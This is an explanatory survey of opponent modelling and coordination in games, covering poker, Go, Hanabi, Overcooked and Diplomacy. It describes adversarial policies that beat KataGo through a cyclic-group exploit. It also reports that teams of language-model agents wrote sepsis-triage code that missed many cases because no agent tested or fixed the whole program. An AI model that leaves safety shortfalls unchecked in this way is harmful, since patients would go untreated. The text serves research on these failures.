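A60 is a very weak program, yet it beat every best response except the one designed to beat it. CFR5 beat all seven programs without a model of any of them, but it won only 93 of a possible 2,170 from A60. It could win without a model because many mistakes in poker, unlike a bias in matching pennies, lose money even against an opponent who isn't looking for them.

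Small errors in the model also reduced winnings. Two of the programs differed only in how long their equilibrium computation had run. The best response to the second program won 106 against it, while the best response to the first won 75 against the second.

The harm from an inaccurate opponent model also depends on how the agent plans. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, compared two planning methods in a simple war game. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible moves, generally did better with a model of the opponent, even an inaccurate one. A method that evolves a single sequence of actions did worse with an inaccurate model. When it faced an unknown opponent and had little computing time, it did better with no explicit model.

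### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise for an agent that only partly trusts its model of the opponent. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever works best against the agent. It then computes an equilibrium of this modified game, and its own strategy in that equilibrium is called a restricted Nash response. This is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1.

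In matching pennies with the 60% model, a matcher who leans towards heads expects

p · 0.2(2x − 1) − (1 − p)(2x − 1) = (1.2p − 1)(2x − 1)

If p is below 5/6, this is negative for every x above one half, so the matcher should toss a coin. If p is above 5/6, the matcher should always show heads. The game is too simple for any probability of heads between one half and 1 to be useful.

Poker has many decision points, and an agent can deviate from equilibrium at those where the model predicts a large gain and the risk is small. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a small part of the winnings against the modelled opponent greatly reduced exploitability. They also proved that no equally safe policy wins more against that opponent than a restricted Nash response. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example from Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker.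 Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the best response's exploitability.

Choosing at random before each hand between the equilibrium policy and the best response is a poor substitute for a restricted response. When Li and Huang did this with the same model and the same p, the mixture had an exploitability of 2.04, compared with 0.15 for their own method. The mixture has some of the best response's extreme weaknesses, whereas a restricted response is designed to withstand a free opponent.

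### Safe exploitation

An agent can also limit its risk over a whole match. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a rule by Ganzfried and Sandholm under which the agent risks no more than the profit it has made from the opponent's mistakes.

Under this rule, the matcher in matching pennies can never stop tossing a coin, because no choice the opponent makes loses money on average against a coin toss. Lucky wins don't count, since a perfect opponent would also lose some rounds by chance. But if the opponent sometimes forgets to show a coin and forfeits 1 each time, the matcher can show heads for five rounds after five forfeits. This gains 1 on average if the opponent has the 60% bias. If the opponent anticipates this and shows tails every time, the matcher loses the 5 it gained from the forfeits and is back at 0, the value of the game.

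Li and Huang's agent has a fixed risk budget per hand. It keeps a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action, and reacts only when the whole interval lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then models the opponent as deviating by the smallest amount the interval allows. In matching pennies, where the equilibrium frequency is 50%, the agent would react to an interval from 63% to 75% heads and assume 63%. It would almost never react to a player who shows heads 60% of the time.

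The agent computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before playing a response, it calculates how much the strongest possible opponent could win against that response, and discards it if the amount exceeds the budget. The agent can therefore win less if its model is wrong, but its expected losses stay within the limit. Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, the agent gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waits for enough evidence to commit fully. That method never acted against the 12 opponents whose mistakes were small and spread out. In a larger version of Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang's agent also often failed to gather enough evidence in short matches.

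The safety check requires calculating the worst case exactly, which is feasible only in small games. In full no-limit hold'em, players must use an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's existing approximate policy. The agent can then exploit opponents while still guaranteeing itself at least this lower payoff.

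### Poker programs

The best-known poker programs relied mainly on the minimax guarantee. Many used counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and records, at every decision point, how much more each alternative action would have earned. This difference is the action's regret, and the program then favours the actions with the highest regret. In two-player zero-sum games, its average policy approaches an equilibrium.

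In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used a variant of this method to compute a nearly perfect policy for two-player limit hold'em. The programs DeepStack and Libratus then beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips. None of these programs needed a model of the specific opponent they were playing. Researchers have since moved on to larger games, such as the board game Stratego, and to programs that win more from weak opponents without becoming vulnerable themselves.

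### Superhuman Go programs with large weaknesses

The guarantee holds only for the minimax policy itself, and a program that beats every professional may still be far from that policy. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) shows this gap in Connect Four and Chomp, where perfect play is known. Programs that learned by self-play were strong overall but kept missing moves that perfect play required.

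Nobody can compute perfect play for Go, but if colours are assigned at random and ties are impossible, the game is symmetric, so a minimax policy would win at least half its games against any opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, fell far short of that minimum.

KataGo learned by self-play, but Wang and colleagues trained attackers against a fixed copy of it. When an attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights. The attackers thus had a very good model of their opponent, whereas a minimax player uses no such model.

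The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, or looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Once the researchers prevented KataGo from passing this way, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before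 the capture.

Both attackers played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

#### Later defences

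In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using cyclic positions as the starting point for a small fraction of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but training it further brought its win rate back up to 47%. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of this defence, along with two other defences. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

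| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | KataGo's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, which induces KataGo to give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
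| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, the 65% attacker dropped to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping any fixed attack is easy, but a new attacker trains against the current defence, often with a small fraction of the computing power that the defended program used.

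The vision transformer was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks, which rules out the convolutional network as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that expose its errors. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026. The developers have reported gains in strength and efficiency, but no results against cyclic attacks. Since the earlier transformer was vulnerable, the switch alone is weak evidence that KataGo can now resist them.

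Ordinary play against KataGo has also improved. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a two-stone head start, and the second game was the first official win by a professional against KataGo, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. Shin needed that head start to win, whereas the cyclic attack had beaten an earlier version of KataGo that started nine stones ahead.

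### Three or more players

With a third player, even an exact equilibrium policy no longer guarantees an agent its equilibrium payoff. Suppose three people each show a coin, and anyone who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three show the same side, nobody pays. The payoffs always sum to zero, and everyone tossing their coin is an equilibrium that gives each player 0 on average.

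But a player who tosses a coin is no longer safe. If the other two always show heads, the coin-tosser is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. If one always shows heads and the other always shows tails, the coin-tosser is always in the majority and gains 1 per round.

The equilibria aren't interchangeable either. "All heads" and "all tails" are both equilibria, and a player who follows one while everyone else follows the other loses 2 every round. Although the game is zero-sum, each player has to know which convention the others follow or whether they have formed an alliance.

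*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) concludes that equilibrium play has no compelling theoretical justification outside two-player zero-sum games. It can still work well in practice. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker with methods similar to those used for two players, though no theorem guaranteed that they would work.

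### Rivals who are not enemies

A game between two competitors also isn't zero-sum if one's loss isn't exactly the other's gain. Equilibrium and minimax policies can then differ. When the inspector and the contractor chose simultaneously, the inspector's equilibrium policy was to check site A with probability 0.75, for an expected loss of 0.5. But if the contractor then skimps at B every day, perhaps by mistake, the inspector loses 0.75 on average. The minimax policy, choosing a site by coin toss, still guarantees an expected loss of 0.5.

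A minimax policy still guarantees a minimum payoff in such games, but it may be far too cautious. In the next example, a bakery decides whether to expand while its rival decides whether to sell below cost. The bakery's payoff is listed first.

| | Rival charges normal prices | Rival sells below cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery expands** | 4, 2 | −2, −3 |
| **Bakery stays small** | 1, 5 | 1, 1 |

The bakery's minimax policy is to stay small, which guarantees it a profit of 1. The rival could hurt an expanded bakery by selling below cost, but that would hurt the rival too. A rival that cares only about its own profit will charge normal prices, so a bakery that knows this should expand and earn 4.

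*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) offers a compromise that also works with more than two players. The agent assumes that each opponent does the worst possible thing with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response. The bakery's expected payoff from expanding is then 4(1 − ε) − 2ε, or 4 − 6ε. This is more than 1 when ε is below one half, so the bakery should expand if it thinks the rival is more likely to pursue its own profit than to try to ruin the bakery.

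## Why do agents with the same goal still need to model each other?

Agents in a fully cooperative setting have no reason to mislead or harm each other. But there are often several equally good ways to reach the shared goal, and each works only if everyone follows it. For the two drivers on the narrow road, minimax guarantees only an even chance of passing safely, while a shared convention would make safe passage certain.

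### When a partner makes a mistake

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games in which an AI picks a branch of a tree and a human then picks an outcome from that branch. In the zero-sum game, the AI wants a high number and the human wants a low one. The AI picks the branch where it expects the human to choose a 3, and if the human makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the common-payoff game, both want a high number. The AI picks the branch that contains an 8, but if the human makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

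If the human slips with probability e, the AI's expected payoffs are:

- in the zero-sum tree: 3(1 − e) + 7e = 3 + 4e
- in the common-payoff tree: 8(1 − e) + e = 8 − 7e

In the zero-sum tree, the AI can ignore e because mistakes can only raise its payoff above the 3 it planned for. In the common-payoff tree, it needs an estimate of e. For example, if another branch guaranteed 5, the AI should take that branch whenever e is above 3/7.

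Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why programs trained by self-play could beat human experts at competitive games without training against humans. The same training might fail in cooperative games, because it teaches an agent to rely on its partner playing exactly as it does.

### The Overcooked experiment

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for a shared reward of 20. The kitchen layouts are awkward, so the cooks have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other.

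The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They trained a human model, a neural network that imitates how people play, on one half. They then trained a second network, the "proxy human", on the other half and used it in place of a real person during testing.

Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match even a program that imitated people. Agents trained in a small population of other agents had the same problem. An agent trained with the human model did much better. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while their partner filled the other.

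Sixty people then each played with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than with the proxy human, perhaps because real people work out an agent's habits and adapt to them. The analysis left out 41 recordings, many of which showed people mostly getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

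A human model can also make an agent perform worse. In two of the kitchens, the researchers tested planners, which calculate their moves in advance instead of learning by trial and error. A planner that knew exactly how the proxy human would behave did well. A planner that relied on the human model did much worse with the proxy human than one that assumed an optimal partner. To keep the planning manageable, the researchers made all the players deterministic, so after a wrong prediction the two cooks could get stuck repeating the same moves for the rest of the game. The learning agent benefited from the same kind of imperfect model. As in Goodman and Lucas's war game, the harm from an inaccurate model depended on how the agent planned.

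### Coordinating with strangers

Often an agent has no recordings of its future partners. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several companies whose self-driving cars will meet in unfamiliar traffic. The companies can agree in advance on a general training method, but not on what the cars should do in particular situations. Each company trains its cars separately, and the cars have to work together at their first meeting. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination and usually measure success at it by cross-play.

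The Cat and Dog game, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in a later paper, shows the difficulty. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses the following version. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob, who is behind a wall, tries to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without affecting the payoff, or she can give up 5 to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Alice can also end the game for a payoff of 1, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.

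If both players know that "on" means cat, they earn 10 every time. But "on means dog" would work just as well. If Bob doesn't know which convention Alice is using and guesses anyway, the signal is worth

½ · 10 + ½ · (−10) = 0

Removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5 under any convention. If Bob shares Alice's convention with probability q, signalling is worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is more than removing the wall is worth only if q is above 0.75. Alice therefore needs to be fairly sure of Bob's convention before she uses the light, even though she has no doubt about his goal.

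### Training agents to assume less

Self-play effectively sets q to 1, because the partner in training always follows the same convention. Several other methods make weaker assumptions.

#### Other-Play

Other-Play prevents agents from relying on labels that could just as well have been swapped. In every training game, it gives each agent a version of the game with interchangeable parts randomly relabelled. If φ is a relabelling and J is the pair's expected payoff, the method looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

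the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ

In Cat and Dog, swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout doesn't change the game. An agent that signals with the light will therefore find that its partner misreads it half the time, and will learn to remove the wall instead.

Hu and colleagues illustrate Other-Play with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, which earns 1 with a copy of itself but on average only 1/9, about 0.11, with a stranger who has settled on one of the nine at random. An agent trained by Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out.

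They also tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players must play cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25, and can give each other only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. This encourages conventions in which a hint conveys more than its literal meaning. In one mismatched pair of self-play agents, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card".

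| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was playable, which encouraged agents to rely on what hints literally reveal. Twenty members of a board game club then played with the best Other-Play agent and with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

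Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it doesn't rule out every arbitrary convention. One agent in the experiment used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play permits this convention because relabelling the colours doesn't change it, but a partner has no way of knowing it. Several policies may also be optimal by Other-Play's standard but fail when paired with each other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a rule for breaking ties between them.

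#### Off-Belief Learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, restrict what an agent may infer from its partner's past actions. The agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if all players had followed a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. But it plans as if everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. The value of a position is therefore

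V(h) = the average of V(τ, π₁) over histories τ drawn from B(h, π₀)

Here h is what the agent has seen, and B(h, π₀) gives the probability of each full history that fits h, assuming everyone has followed π₀.

In Cat and Dog, an Alice who acted at random would be equally likely to turn on the light for either animal, so Bob learns nothing from the light and declines to guess. Alice expects this, and she also expects Bob to guess correctly if he sees the animal, so she removes the wall.

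Alice would do worse if she also treated Bob's future actions as random. She would expect him to choose at random among "cat", "dog" and declining even after she removed the wall, for an expected payoff of about 0.17. Subtracting 5 for removing the wall leaves about −4.8, so she would end the game for a payoff of 1.

Hu and colleagues proved that their method has a unique solution for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agents' choices. Agents that train separately should therefore arrive at the same policy without anyone having to list the game's symmetries. In Hanabi, the method scored 20.92 without any conventions. Self-play agents score about 24 when paired with copies of themselves, so conventions seem to be worth roughly three points.

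Repeating the process lets the agent draw limited inferences from past actions. The second version of the agent interprets those actions as if they came from the first version, which acts sensibly. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner probably knows something that makes it bad.

#### Fictitious Co-Play

An agent can also practise with many different partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used this approach in Fictitious Co-Play, which they describe in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play in a version of Overcooked and kept three copies of each agent, from before training, about halfway through and the end. The separate training runs produced different conventions, and the three copies represented different levels of skill. The researchers then trained a new agent to do as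 well as possible with all of these partners. Because the partners no longer learned, the new agent had to adapt to them.

The new agent did better when its training included less skilled partners. With a proxy human, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

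In a study with 114 people, the agent outperformed one that had practised with a human model, and people preferred playing with it. The human model had only five recorded games per kitchen to learn from, compared with about 16 in Carroll and colleagues' work, so the result doesn't show that human data are useless. Carroll and colleagues' population of agents had also failed to help, but it contained only three agents, which trained together. Strouse and colleagues note that agents who train together for a shared reward tend to end up playing alike.

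| Method | What the agent assumes about its partner | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | It follows exactly the same conventions | Only the game |
| Training with a human model | It plays like the people in the recordings | Recordings of human play |
| Other-Play | It may have relabelled anything interchangeable | A list of the game's symmetries |
| Off-Belief Learning | Its past actions reveal nothing beyond what the rules guarantee, but it will act sensibly from now on | An agreed starting policy and a simulator |
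| Fictitious Co-Play | It resembles someone in the training pool | A sufficiently varied pool |

### Can language models coordinate without special training?

Two studies from November 2026 seem to give opposite answers. Hayler and colleagues tested language models on nine small coordination games, including Cat and Dog. They told the models to choose policies suited to playing with independently developed partners. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed to coordinate in seven of the nine games, even with another instance of the same model.

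In Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 when paired with itself, and 53% of its games ended with a payoff of 0 or less. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, and 9% of its games ended that way. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the 5 they could have received by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light to signal a cat, and GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as signaling a dog. Each model's written reasoning described its own convention as the usual or natural one.

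Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always removed the wall, but did so only about half the time when they saw a dog and the instructions said their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2's removal rate fell from about 75% of games to about 5%. Relying on a convention would make sense if all copies of a model shared one, but GPT-5.2 now turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not use the light to tell which animal it was.

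Models also had to write a complete policy as a computer program. Many of these programs relied on alphabetical order, for example by matching "cat" with the first signal. This is fragile because in German, dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*). Other programs treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which is the opposite order from programs that sorted the two words alphabetically.

A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions raised the scores of both GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast to exactly 5 in Cat and Dog, with no failures. But it made them too cautious in a ten-round version, where players have time to establish a convention. Without the instruction, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50.

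#### Better results from newer coding agents

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models two hours to write a policy, run it, study the results and revise it. The models received the rules of the game but had no access to the internet or to policies from other runs. They could test a policy only with itself or with partners they had written. The researchers then paired policies from separate runs.

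One of the games was Overcooked V2, a harder set of kitchens. The last two kitchens in the table require partners to establish a convention during play. The earlier methods are self-play, a variant of it, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play.

| Kitchen | Self-play agents with themselves | Self-play agents in cross-play | Best of four earlier methods in cross-play | GPT-6 Astra's programs in cross-play |
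|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 |

Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also beat all four earlier methods in every kitchen. Programs by different models worked well together too, especially those by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

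Results were similar in Yokai, a cooperative card game. With nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. With imperfect memory, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 6.9, compared with 0 for Other-Play. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games.

#### Why the results differ

The models in the second study were mostly newer, and the stronger ones wrote more compatible programs. But newer models are only part of the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that beat every earlier method in the Overcooked V2 table, yet Hayler and colleagues found that in Cat and Dog it removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

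Revision probably accounts for much of the difference. Hayler and colleagues' models wrote their programs in one attempt, while Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision seemed essential for consistently high cross-play scores. In Cat and Dog, testing a program only with itself would favour signalling, which earns 10, over removing the wall, which earns 5, so the model also has to consider how a different partner might behave. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, wrote alternative partners to test its programs against.

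Models may also have read about these games during training. Both Claude models could name all six Overcooked V2 kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any, and no model could reconstruct a layout exactly. The programs also worked well together in two new kitchens the researchers designed, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results. However, models that have learned from similar text may share ideas about what an action means. People also rely on such shared ideas when they coordinate with strangers.

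The two studies used different games, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. The models that succeeded in Overcooked V2 might still choose poorly in Cat and Dog if they had to act immediately.

### Agreeing on conventions in advance

People who play Hanabi often agree on conventions before the game. A widely used set, the H-group conventions, specifies what players should infer from each hint. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a written description of the basic level of these conventions. They then paired the resulting programs with a bot that follows that level and with bots that other researchers had trained on records of human games.

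| Policy | Cross-play with policies of its own type | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, fourth level | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, H-group conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

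Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning coordinated almost perfectly with other agents trained the same way, but did very badly with a partner who expected their hints to follow the H-group conventions. High cross-play scores within one method are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do with partners who follow other rules.

The written conventions raised Claude Fable 5.1's score with the H-group bot by more than five points, to just below the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. They did not consistently help the four models when they played with the bots trained on human games. A description of a convention is useful only if the partner follows it.

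The method in the last row of the table combines the two approaches. The researchers trained a neural network by self-play but penalised it for departing from the moves that GPT-6 Astra's program would have chosen. The network got its conventions from the program and learned to use them skilfully through self-play.

Language models that choose each move directly have done less well. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar et al., 2026) tested 17 older models. The best scored about 15, while expert human players score more than 20. When a weaker model was paired with a stronger one, their score was between those that each model achieved when playing with itself. The models thus avoided the collapse in cross-play that is typical of self-play agents, but they also scored far fewer points with themselves, so their scores had less room to fall.

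### Who checks the work?

Agents with a shared goal also have to know who will do what. Suppose eight programmers are building parts of one system. Any of them could test the whole system, which would take one hour of the team's time, and if nobody does, the team will lose 50 hours. A programmer should run the test if the probability that nobody else will is above 1/50. If each of the other seven seems to have a 1/2 chance of running it, the probability that none will is 1/128. The programmer should therefore leave it to the others, but if all eight reason this way, nobody runs the test.

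In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure among language models. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine copies of the same model to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients meant an average cost of at least $1,445.

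Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

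The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which group members leave a problem to each other. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed sepsis cases, or try to fix it. They tended to stay within their assigned tasks. This is often sensible, because an agent that changes others' work without permission can also do damage.

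Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24.1 percentage points higher than teams. Accounting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically explained 84% of it. They explained less on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Claude Opus 4.7. All the models were Anthropic's, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

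Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Putting one coder in charge made testing and fixing more common, because one agent now knew the job was its own. The written requirements had little effect on testing, but they seemed to make the coders' individual decisions more cautious.

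## What must be modelled when interests partly agree and partly conflict?

In a mixed-motive setting, an agent can still play a minimax policy, but it gives up gains that both sides could have had. If it treats the other agent as a partner, it risks being exploited. The best policy depends on how the other agent will respond over time, and neither that agent's payoffs nor the frequency of its past actions is enough to predict this.

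### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use the following version of the prisoner's dilemma. The first player's payoff comes first.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **First defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. Both players therefore defect in a single round. If the game repeats, cooperating now may also lead the other player to cooperate later.

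An early method by the computer scientist Michael Littman treats every other agent as a friend or a foe. Neither label works well here. A player who assumes the other is a foe always defects, which guarantees at least −2 per round, but two such players never get the −1 they would each get by cooperating. A player who assumes the other is a friend with the same goal always cooperates, and gets −3 per round if the other always defects.

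To do better, a player has to know how the other responds. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability a after a round in which the first player cooperated, and with probability b after a round in which the first player defected. If another round follows with probability γ, then cooperating now instead of defecting changes the first player's expected total by

2γ(a − b) − 1

The 1 is the payoff given up by cooperating, and the rest is the expected return in the next round. Only the difference between a and b matters. The table shows the long-run average payoff per round against five kinds of player when γ is close to 1.

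| Other player's policy | a | b | Payoff from always cooperating | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cooperate 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Extortion | 0.8 | 0 | −1.4 | −2 |

A player who has always cooperated can't distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, however long the record, because both produce cooperation in every round. Yet the best response to tit-for-tat is to keep cooperating, while the best response to unconditional cooperation is to defect. A player who always cooperates also can't distinguish the extortionist from a player who cooperates 80% of the time. Against the extortionist, the constant cooperator gets only −1.4 per round while the extortionist gets −0.8, but the cooperator would do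 even worse by defecting.

The repeated game also has many equilibria. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two who play tit-for-tat if γ is at least one half. The folk theorem shows that there are infinitely many others. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than −2 on average. For example, the first player might defect every fifth round while the second always cooperates, with both defecting forever if either breaks the pattern. The first player then averages −0.8 and the second −1.4. Reversing the roles gives another equilibrium, but if each player insists on the better role, both end up with −2.

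Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, these equilibria differ in value and aren't interchangeable, so a player also needs to know what terms the other expects.

### Two players and seven players in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy shows how much this difference matters. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Each turn, all players give orders to their units simultaneously. A unit can support another unit's move, including another player's, but the support works only if it matches the move exactly. The game as a whole is zero-sum, yet any two players can gain by working together against the rest. Researchers often study no-press Diplomacy, a version without messages in which players can signal cooperation only through their moves.

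In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, by self-play with no human data. In each position, DORA picks a small set of candidate actions for every player, approximates an equilibrium among them and plays its own part of that equilibrium. The results of these games train one neural network to evaluate positions and another to propose actions. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so DORA also searches for better candidates by changing the orders of neighbouring units.

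DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked before 26 official games, in which DORA scored 87% on average, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of chance. Like the Go programs, it could beat strong humans without any model of them, even though it was far from a minimax policy. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of games against it.

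The researchers then trained DORA for the seven-player game and tested one copy against six copies of another program. A program as good as the others would score about 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, had learned from human games. The human-initialised program in the table was trained similarly to DORA but started from networks trained on human games.

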